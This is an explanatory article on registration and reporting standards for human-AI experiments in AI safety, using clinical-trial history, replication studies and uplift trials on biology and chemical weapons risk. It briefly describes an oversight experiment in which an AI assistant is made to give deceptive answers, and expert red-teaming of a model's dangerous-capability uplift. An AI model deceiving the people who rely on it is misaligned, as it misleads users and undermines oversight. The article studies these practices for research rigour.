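# Registration and reporting standards for human-AI experiments in safety research

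## Experiments with people in AI safety and how their results can mislead

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of its evidence comes from testing the systems by themselves. But researchers need experiments with people to settle two of the field's central questions: whether access to an AI system helps someone do harm they could not otherwise have done, and whether people can supervise AI systems well enough to catch their mistakes.

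Medical researchers have run experiments with people for far longer than AI safety researchers have. Under their field's rules, they register a trial publicly before it begins, and journals expect them to follow a checklist when reporting it. AI safety has no binding equivalent. Whether it would benefit from one depends on what its experiments look like, how their results are used and how they go wrong.

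### Uplift, oversight and red-teaming

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with the tools they had before. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

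An oversight experiment measures how well people judge, correct or supervise the output of an AI system. Researchers usually plant errors and see who notices them. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos. For one group, the AI assistant gave correct answers for two rounds and deceptive ones in the third. All participants could check the answers by watching the relevant part of the video, and the researchers logged who did.

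Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures or harmful behaviour in an AI system, and it usually has no comparison group. The AI developer Anthropic describes a typical case in its September 2026 model report on Claude Mythos 5.1 (a model report, also called a system card, is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks). Experts in chemical and biological defence tried to build catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated the model's help as equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it 0.

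Results like these inform decisions about how to release AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, lists uplift trials and expert red-teaming among the evidence on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. One threshold is the ability to stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The company released the model to the public only with filters on advanced biology and cybersecurity requests, and kept the unfiltered version for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* again justifies the biology filters by citing assessments that showed "significant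 uplift" to a malicious actor.

Oversight experiments are more relevant to law. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but such a rule protects people only if effective oversight is possible in practice.

### Reading one trial

The study by Hong and colleagues is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to a treatment group or a comparison group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be keener, or better at biology. Random assignment tends to spread such differences across both groups, so any later difference in their results comes either from the AI or from chance. Most of the statistical analysis in a trial report is an attempt to distinguish the two.

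A trial this long yields dozens of results, and some will look impressive by chance. So researchers choose in advance a primary outcome, the one result on which the study's main conclusion will rest. In this trial, it was finishing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

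The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for a benefit from LLMs. Nine of the 153 participants succeeded, four of them in the LLM group. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the participants, at least four would fall in the LLM group about 76% of the time, which gives the reported p-value of 0.759. A p-value is not the probability that the treatment has no effect, and a high p-value does not show that it has none.

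The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not show that LLMs do not help. The trial had low statistical power, which is the probability that a study will reach significance when an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from LLM users succeeding a quarter as often as internet users to succeeding 2.6 times as often. Hong and colleagues call their own trial underpowered and do not conclude that LLMs do not help.

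Low power also tends to inflate significant results, because in a small study a modest effect reaches significance at the 5% level only when chance has exaggerated it. With very few participants, even the ranking can be due to chance. In June, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three generalists beat all three specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be over the threshold. Yet if the six teams had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise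 with five teams and a newer model, the specialists came out narrowly ahead.

Researchers plan a confirmatory analysis before seeing the data, whereas an exploratory analysis is one that the data suggested. After their primary outcome showed no clear effect, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a new statistical model and estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They labelled this estimate post hoc, meaning devised afterwards. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment with 300 participants on how people learn from an AI's probability estimates, likewise lists its planned analyses and marks one more as exploratory. Exploratory analyses often produce interesting ideas, but the data that suggested an idea cannot also serve as an independent test of it. Readers who aren't told which analyses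 are exploratory may therefore trust those results too much.

### How often published results hold up

In neighbouring fields, published experiments often fail to replicate when independent researchers repeat them. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, using data that the original studies had not used. They counted a claim as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. By that measure, 55.1% of the claims and 49.3% of the papers replicated. For roughly one paper in ten, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

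The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on the correlation scale, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples don't explain the failures to replicate.

Some of this decline was bound to happen, because Tyner and colleagues selected only positive claims, and some positive results are always partly due to chance. They also applied 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, and they warn that one failed replication does not prove the original wrong. Still, "about half" is a fair summary, and earlier replication projects found similar rates.

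None of those papers tested today's AI assistants, so the figure does not directly apply to experiments with them. There is still reason to expect something similar, because uplift and oversight studies borrow their methods from the same sciences and are often small. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies and found a median sample of 110 people, compared with about 206 for the original studies in the replication project. A study with 110 people has roughly a 75% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and less than a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If true effects in AI experiments are as modest as the replicated ones, many of these studies are too small to detect them.

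Research practices in the field are another worry. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, reports having read hundreds of experimental papers on how people work with AI. Fewer than 10% had openly available data, and hardly any had fixed their analyses in advance. This is one practitioner's impression, not a systematic count, and there are exceptions. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) all have public data and analysis plans written beforehand. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, nonetheless say the evaluation of advanced AI has virtually no established standards. As reasons to write some, they cite the replication results and a finding that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the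 original.

### Three ways a literature misleads

A body of research can mislead in three ways, even when every researcher is honest. Each practice in the coming sections mainly addresses one of them.

Some studies are never published, and this can make a useless tool look effective. If twenty teams test such a tool at the 5% significance level, on average one will find a significant benefit. If only that team publishes, readers see one positive study and never learn about the other nineteen. The social science literature seems to show this kind of selective publication. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of all claims were statistically significant, which is hard to believe if researchers published everything they tried.

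In AI safety the gaps have other causes too. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for proprietary or security reasons. The true share may well be higher, because only one of the people interviewed worked at an AI company. In psychology the missing results are mostly the dull ones, but a security review would hold back a study in which the AI helped a great deal, and a developer might do the same for commercial reasons. So the published record could understate the danger as easily as overstate it, and an outsider cannot tell which. Registration is meant to address this problem by having researchers enter a study in a public, dated registry before it begins, so that its existence is known whatever it finds.

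A published study can also mislead because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Suppose a tool has no effect, and an experiment tests it on ten independent outcomes, each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40% chance of at least one false positive. If the researchers then present that one outcome as the one they had planned to test, readers will think the risk of error was 5%.

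Real studies often give researchers many analyses to choose from. Hong and colleagues had four tasks besides the introductory one, two standards for each (full success and an intermediate milestone), and two ways of counting participants (everyone who entered the trial, or only those who attended nearly all of it). That makes at least sixteen defensible tests. Because the tests overlap, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the 56% expected from sixteen independent tests, but it is still well above 5%. The choice of test can also change the conclusion. On cell culture, the LLM group did better with a p-value of 0.059 when everyone was counted and 0.025 when only the regular attenders were, so only the second result meets the conventional 0.05 threshold. Hong and colleagues reported both results, neither of which was their primary outcome, but a less careful team could have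 reported only the second.

Preregistration addresses this fault. Researchers make a dated record of their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analyses before they see the data. This comes with a check for outcome switching, which is reporting different outcomes from those specified in advance without disclosing the change.

Some reports give too little detail for readers to judge the results. In June, Anthropic described a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help and three worked with the internet alone. Its section on the chemical results reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but gives no scores for either group. Readers cannot tell whether "significant" is meant in the statistical or the everyday sense, which matters with groups this small. If all seven scored above all three, that would be strong evidence, because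 it would happen by chance only once in 120 times, but a little overlap between the groups would be enough to lose statistical significance. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often leave out key details of method because of safety concerns. Those concerns sometimes justify the omission, but readers still need the details to judge the results.

Even a full report can hide important differences within a category. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 60 people in the LLM group requested materials for the DNA-assembly task. The researchers counted 56 of them as having chosen the right DNA fragments, but only 12 went on to succeed. Poor lab technique seemed to be the obstacle, which would reassure anyone worried about AI and biological weapons. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked the participants' laboratory notebooks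 and found that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. This raised the number with the wrong fragments from 4 to 27, and another four had picked the wrong assembly method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original coding. Bad advice from the 2025 models therefore caused part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

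Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a protocol or paper must state, and they are meant to fill the gaps in how studies are described. Outsiders need participant-level data, meaning each participant's records rather than group totals, to redo a classification as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

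## Registration as a public record that a study exists

Registration lets readers count the studies that researchers started and notice which ones never reported results, whereas preregistration lets them compare a finished study with its plan. People often confuse the two, and some websites collect both on one form. A study can have one without the other. For example, a public entry may give little more than a title and a sponsor, and a detailed plan may be stored in a file that nobody outside the team can open.

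The largest registry of medical trials is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine launched in 2000. Gresham, Meinert and colleagues (2022), in *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, analysed its entries for 274,043 trials. Each entry lists the trial's sponsor, condition, treatment, number of participants, eligibility rules, start date and status, and whether treatments are assigned by chance. Researchers can later add the full protocol and a summary of results. Depending on the starting year, between 7% and 19% of trials had the status "unknown", meaning that nobody had confirmed for two years whether the trial was still recruiting. These entries are still useful because an outsider can write to the sponsor and ask what happened.

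An entry is prospective if researchers make it before they enrol participants, and retrospective if they make it afterwards. Someone who already knows the results can choose which studies to enter, so a registry full of retrospective entries may look complete when it isn't. The leading medical journals require an entry by the time the first participant enrols, while US law allows another 21 days (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018, *Registration of published randomized trials*). Three weeks matter little in medicine, where the typical trial that began in 2015 took 1.6 years to complete. But an online oversight experiment can recruit and test everyone in a day, so under the US deadline researchers could register it after seeing all the data.

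### The antidepressant trials that journals never printed

Counting the studies that were never published requires a full list of the studies that took place. Such lists are rare, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has them for approved drugs. A company seeking approval must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's group took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and searched the journals for matching articles.

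| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Journals had published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) looked positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive. The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and 69% larger for one drug. Turner's group could not tell whether the companies had never submitted the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them.

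A public registry would have shown that the 23 unpublished trials existed, but not what they found. It would have helped less with the 11 trials whose negative results were published as positive, because a reader has to compare the article with the original plan to detect those.

The rules had changed by the time this study appeared. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that, starting in 2005, its member journals would consider only trials registered before enrolment. In 2007 the US Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials of drugs and medical devices. The same law introduced a duty to post results, normally within a year of the trial's completion. Trinquart and colleagues cite the painkiller rofecoxib as one example of why registration matters. Evidence had linked it to heart attacks by 2000, but the main publication left out findings on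 heart safety, and the drug stayed on the market until 2004.

Reporting was more accurate for newer drugs. In a 2022 update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). The update gives the latter figure as 11% for the older drugs, slightly above the 3 in 36 originally counted. Journals exaggerated the average effect of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older ones.

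It is hard to say how much of this was due to registration, because the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial may be harder to leave unpublished. There were also only 30 newer trials, all of one class of drug.

The trials of vilazodone, a newer drug, suggest that registration does matter. Companies ran seven placebo-controlled trials of it. Two were positive, and both have registry numbers and journal articles. The other five, with 2,050 participants in total, were negative, and Turner and colleagues list neither a registry number nor a publication for any of them. A careful search of the journals and the registry would therefore have found only the two positive trials. The negative ones were found only in the FDA's files. Nobody could repeat Turner's comparison in AI safety, because developers do not have to send a regulator the results of every uplift study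 they run, so no such files exist.

### How many researchers comply

ClinicalTrials.gov lists 1,873 trials that started in 2000 and 22,131 that started in 2020. This growth does not show what share of trials researchers register. Trinquart and colleagues pooled 40 audits covering 8,773 published randomised trials and found that researchers had registered 53% of the trials, and only 20% prospectively.

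The trend was upward. The share of trials with a registry entry rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, and a smaller set of audits suggests that prospective entry rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Large trials and those with industry money did better than the rest. Still, journals had printed every one of these trials, years after the editors announced their rule. Some of those journals never adopted it, and others evidently did not check. (Trinquart and colleagues did not register a protocol for their own review, either.)

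Posting results is a separate duty that applies to fewer studies. By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies, but US law did not cover most of them. The law excludes observational studies, the earliest drug trials and tests of behavioural interventions, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains.

The 2025 audit *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials, some with no legal duty to post results, for five years after completion. Only 46% had posted summary results in the registry. Many of the others had published in a journal or presented at a conference, but 19% had reported nothing anywhere. The audit cites a posting rate of 77% among trials with a legal duty to post, and concludes that a mandate seems to help even when nobody collects fines. That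 is plausible, though trials under a mandate also differ from other trials in other ways.

The newest official figure is a little worse. The FDA (2026) found no submitted results for 29.6% of trials that were very probably required to report them. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not say which years the figure covers.

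People disagree about why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable findings. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, reply that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible for reporting. Both are probably right about some trials. The cause matters less to a reader weighing the evidence than to a prosecutor, because the published record will be too favourable if bad results are even slightly more likely to go missing.

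Enforcement has been weak. The FDA can fine an offender $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a 2025 survey of US academic centres. At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $5.4 million. But by April 2026 the agency had sent only 232 warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and Columbia Gorge News reported that none had led to a fine. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

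Results are available for about seven in ten of the trials the law covers, even though apparently no one has ever been fined under it. By comparison, *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found posted results for only 47 of 842 completed studies of medical AI (5.6%), many of which probably fall outside the law. Some of the others will have appeared in journals, but the gap suggests that AI researchers who register a study voluntarily will not necessarily return to the registry to report the results.

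### Where an AI safety study can be registered

US trial law does not normally cover uplift and oversight experiments, because they test what people do with software, not how a drug or medical device works. Researchers can still use a general registry. The Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted accept studies from any field, and the American Economic Association runs a registry for randomised trials in the social sciences. No registry dedicated to AI safety experiments appears to exist, so anyone counting the uplift studies now under way would have to search several sites for a kind of study that has no agreed label.

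The sites also differ in how much they let authors hide. The economists' registry publishes a basic entry at once and lets authors conceal some design details until the trial is over. OSF lets authors keep an entry private for up to four years, after which it becomes public. AsPredicted keeps an entry private until its authors release it, which they may never do.

A permanently private entry does not count as registration in the sense used here, because it leaves no public record that the study exists. Suppose a developer runs five uplift studies, files a private plan for each, and later publishes one study along with its plan. Readers can check that this study followed its plan, which is useful, but they don't know about the other four, which may have had different results. Although the developer preregistered all five studies, it registered only one, and did so after learning the result.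 Private filing also lets a researcher file two opposite predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

OSF's four-year limit on embargoes is better, because the entry eventually becomes public. But a company might take only weeks after an uplift study to decide whether to release a model, and the model would be long out of date by the time the embargo ended. To be useful, a safety registry would have to make at least the existence of each study public from the start.

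Unpublished studies are a problem in uplift research too. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they did not expect to publish three of the 16 uplift studies discussed, or 19%. The same share of the California trials reported nothing, but the uplift sample is far too small for the match to mean much. More importantly, an auditor can name every California trial that reported nothing and write to the people responsible, because each one has a registry entry. The three uplift studies became known only because their researchers agreed to an interview, and outsiders still cannot tell which studies they are.

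Even studies that developers report can lack facts that any registry entry would contain. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. They could not give the number of participants for four of the evaluations, and for one they could not say whether each person had worked under one condition or several.

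### Europe's register of real-world tests

The closest thing to a legal duty to register a study is in Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, which allows companies to test high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. A company must first get the national market surveillance authority's approval for a testing plan. It must also register the test in an EU database, with the company's contact details, a description of the system and a summary of the plan.

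Tests in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that is closed to the public, and tests in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Under Article 71, even the ordinary entries are visible only to the European Commission and the surveillance authorities, unless the company agrees to make them public. This gives officials a useful list of tests, but it does not let other researchers notice that a result is missing.

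Article 60 would not cover most safety experiments. It applies to tests that use a system for its intended purpose and take place outside the laboratory. Uplift studies examine misuse, usually of a general-purpose chatbot, and most oversight experiments use invented cases in a laboratory or online. Its registration duty might apply to a trial in which recruiters check a new screening tool's recommendations about real applicants.

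As adopted in 2024, the Act said Article 60 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but those are in a different chapter from Article 60.

### Proposals for a safety registry

Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, to host a secure track for preregistration. Researchers would deposit their protocol in a repository open to approved auditors but not to the public, and independent experts would review the method before data collection began. The institutes would also keep secure registries of results from different developers to spot trends across the industry.

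This would give officials much of what the FDA's drug files gave Turner. For everyone else, it would have the same weakness as a private entry on AsPredicted, unless each sealed protocol came with a short public notice. The notice could name the sponsor, broad subject, planned number of participants and expected end date. Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured a similar split for results, with enough public detail to interpret a study and controlled access to the dangerous parts. A notice such as "biology uplift study, 150 novices, ending in August" seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Developers already announce in their model reports that they run such studies.

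*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post that considers a public database for the whole field, raises a subtler worry about secrecy. If researchers register a study and then don't publish it, an outsider may be able to guess that the AI helped a great deal, and in which area. This worry is serious, but it depends on researchers publishing their reassuring results and withholding the alarming ones. They could avoid the problem by sending detailed results from all studies in the most dangerous areas to the sealed repository, whatever they find. They would have to commit to this at registration, before they have any data.

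Another concern raised in the post is that a registry could draw attention to dangerous research by leaving it out, since a novice who sees an obvious gap may wonder what belongs there. But the same argument would count against any clear overview of the field, as is acknowledged in the post.

The database described in the post would include a venue for negative and neutral results. Researchers would submit their protocol in advance and ideally receive a guarantee of publication whatever they found. Others could then avoid repeating ideas that had already failed, and automated researchers might one day draw on thousands of small null results that no human would have time to read. The post ultimately opposes the full version, largely because writing up a failed experiment takes time and earns little credit. Someone competent also has to review it, since a careless team's failure is barely evidence.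 The post suggests less demanding substitutes, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from senior researchers.

That may be the right call for AI safety research as a whole, where many experiments involve only a model and some code, and a team can run dozens in a week. But experiments with people are slower and much more expensive, and there are far fewer of them. Paskov and colleagues could find only 53 people to approach about uplift studies. A registry limited to this kind of work might gain a few dozen entries a year. Filling in a short form adds almost nothing to the cost of an eight-week trial with 153 participants. The expensive part of the proposal is the venue for null results, and a registry can start without one.

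Medical journal editors could make researchers register their trials because researchers wanted to publish in good journals. Journals have little influence over AI developers, who can publish an uplift study in their own model report. Funders have more influence over academics, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that grants should require preregistration and the deposit of data. Grant conditions would not apply to a study that a developer pays for and runs itself. Only a law, or a commitment by companies that outsiders could check, would cover those studies.

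Outsiders can check a good deal without legal power. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a public tracker of overdue results from US trials, listed by sponsor, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The tracker depends on a list of the trials and a rule about when each one must report, both of which AI safety lacks.

Independent researchers who study a company's model also need the right to publish. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended writing that right into the contract. But a team that depends on the developer for model access may be unable to insist on it. If the AI institutes or the main funders refused to support any study without such a clause, individual teams would not have to negotiate one themselves.

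## Preregistration as a commitment to hypotheses and analyses

A registration shows that a study exists, but readers need a preregistration, a dated record of the hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, to check whether the researchers chose these before they saw the data. *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* (Besançon, Nosek and colleagues, 2024) adds that the record should be in a public repository where nobody can alter it.

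A preregistration can be very loose. A researcher who registers only the hypothesis "People with the AI system will do better than people without it" can decide later how to score performance, whom to exclude and which test to run. A statistical analysis plan settles those details by specifying how the researchers will calculate and test each outcome, ideally so exactly that a stranger could apply the plan to the finished data and get the same main result. Even a perfect plan does not make the question good or the sample large enough, and researchers can depart from it or never publish.

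Researchers who write a registered report give up more freedom. They send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, so reviewers can criticise the design while the researchers can still change it. If the journal accepts the study, it agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers no longer need a striking result to get published, though they may want one for other reasons, such as having a product to sell. The extra round of review delays the start of the study.

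Psychologists normally expect a preregistration to include an analysis plan, but economists do not. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) points out that the economists' main registry requires only minimal information and that about half of authors attach a plan. Many readers probably don't know that a "preregistered" economics study may have no analysis plan.

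### From free choices to flattering results

The case for preregistration rests on four claims: analysts have many defensible choices; if they choose after seeing the data, they tend to favour the result they want, often without noticing; a dated plan makes such late choices visible; and somebody compares the plan with the paper.

Analysts have choices in how they analyse their data. Brodeur and colleagues collected the main test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Even without robustness checks, they found 15,992 results, or about 51 per paper.

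It is harder to show that late choices favour the wanted result, because outsiders never see the analyses that researchers drop. Medicine provides striking evidence. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication. Registration required researchers to name a primary outcome, so they could no longer pick the most flattering of several measures at the end.

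Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. A drug is less likely to show a benefit over an existing treatment than over a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry involvement should make results more favourable, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some. They thought a shortage of promising drugs was unlikely, since the treatments already had regulatory approval. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

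The decline may also be partly due to a change in what the trials measured. In their tables, ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to shift than deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. This cannot explain the whole decline, because among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

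The timing is a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers could not have registered at the outset, though registering partway through might still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end. Because every early trial was unregistered and every later one registered, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin state that they cannot show causation.

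In the same study, 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, nearly half of the later trials could have looked like successes, close to the earlier 57%. The earlier researchers certainly had the opportunity to switch outcomes this way, and it is a reasonable guess that they did.

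### Detailed plans and vague ones

If a dated plan restrains researchers, studies with plans should show fewer signs of p-hacking, which means trying or selecting analyses until one comes out significant. Brodeur and colleagues looked for one such sign, too many p-values just below 0.05 and too few just above. This pattern appears when researchers p-hack borderline results to make them significant.

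Brodeur and colleagues examined 314 papers, 83 of which counted as preregistered. Preregistration by itself made no visible difference to how often borderline results fell on the significant side. They also estimated that a significant result made publication 1.65 times as likely for preregistered trials and 1.67 times as likely for the rest.

Separating the 44 preregistered papers with an analysis plan from the 39 without one changed the findings. Borderline results were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant in papers with a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as null results in papers with a plan, compared with 2.09 times in papers without one.

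Many of the preregistration entries were too vague to constrain researchers. Some listed a primary outcome as broad as "health outcomes", where a strict reader would want something like the number of cardiac arrests. About a third of the estimates in preregistered papers were for outcomes that the entry did not mention.

This is decent evidence that detail matters, but it has limitations. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison between papers with and without analysis plans, and they label it exploratory. They found no difference at the looser 10% significance threshold. Papers with plans also did no better than papers with no preregistration, which is surprising if plans reduce p-hacking. One possible reason is that different kinds of researchers choose each option. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that plans might work less well if journals or funders make them compulsory,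 since people who write one only because they must may do so carelessly.

Registered reports show a much larger difference. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in psychology were true, the share of significant results would equal the studies' average power, so a literature without selection could reach 96% only if psychologists tested almost no false hypotheses and their studies almost never missed a real effect. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But the 52-point gap probably overstates the format's effect, because researchers were not randomly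 assigned to it and some may choose it for ideas they doubt, knowing that the journal will publish a null result.

### Whether anybody opens the plan

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* about the benefits of rigorous methods, including preregistration and large samples. According to a news report copied to a statistics mailing list, the replication rate for 16 new findings was 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses. Brian Nosek, a co-author and one of the best-known advocates of preregistration, heads the Center for Open Science, which presented the result as a demonstration that "low replicability of social-behavioral scientific studies is not inevitable".

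The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer showed that the project originally set out to test whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes the effect decline, not to measure replicability. The retracted paper's authors had not preregistered the analyses behind their headline claim, although they said they had. According to the retraction notice, they also selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

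Jessica (2024), a computer scientist, describes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* her work as a reviewer in the journal's investigation, which took more than seven months. She looked for the preregistrations that the paper claimed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. The journal had published the paper even though two peer reviewers complained about missing details on the pilots.

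The public files worked as intended, because outsiders could use them to prove that the paper did not match the plan. But the check happened only after publication, and only because a few people spent many unpaid hours on an unusually prominent paper. An ordinary preregistered study may never get such a careful check. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to Jessica's post, argued that preregistration can improve good science but cannot make bad science good. He thinks it helps indirectly, because strong-looking results become harder to get from a weak study and researchers then have less reason to run one.

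### When no effect is the good news

Most of this evidence concerns researchers who hoped to find an effect. A developer testing whether its model helps people build weapons usually hopes to find none. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, note that developers have a strong incentive to present their systems in a positive light. In an uplift study, that incentive turns some of the usual safeguards upside down. A small sample or a strict significance threshold makes it harder to find an effect, which is bad news for a psychologist and can be convenient for a developer. (A campaign group that wants to show that a model is dangerous has the ordinary incentive.)

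An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The statistical argument about it is still relevant, although the model it tested, GPT-4, is long out of date. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. It randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use only the internet and gave the rest GPT-4 as well, making four groups of 25. Everyone worked on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

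That verdict depended on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5%. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students, which makes 50 tests. If the correction covered all of them, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

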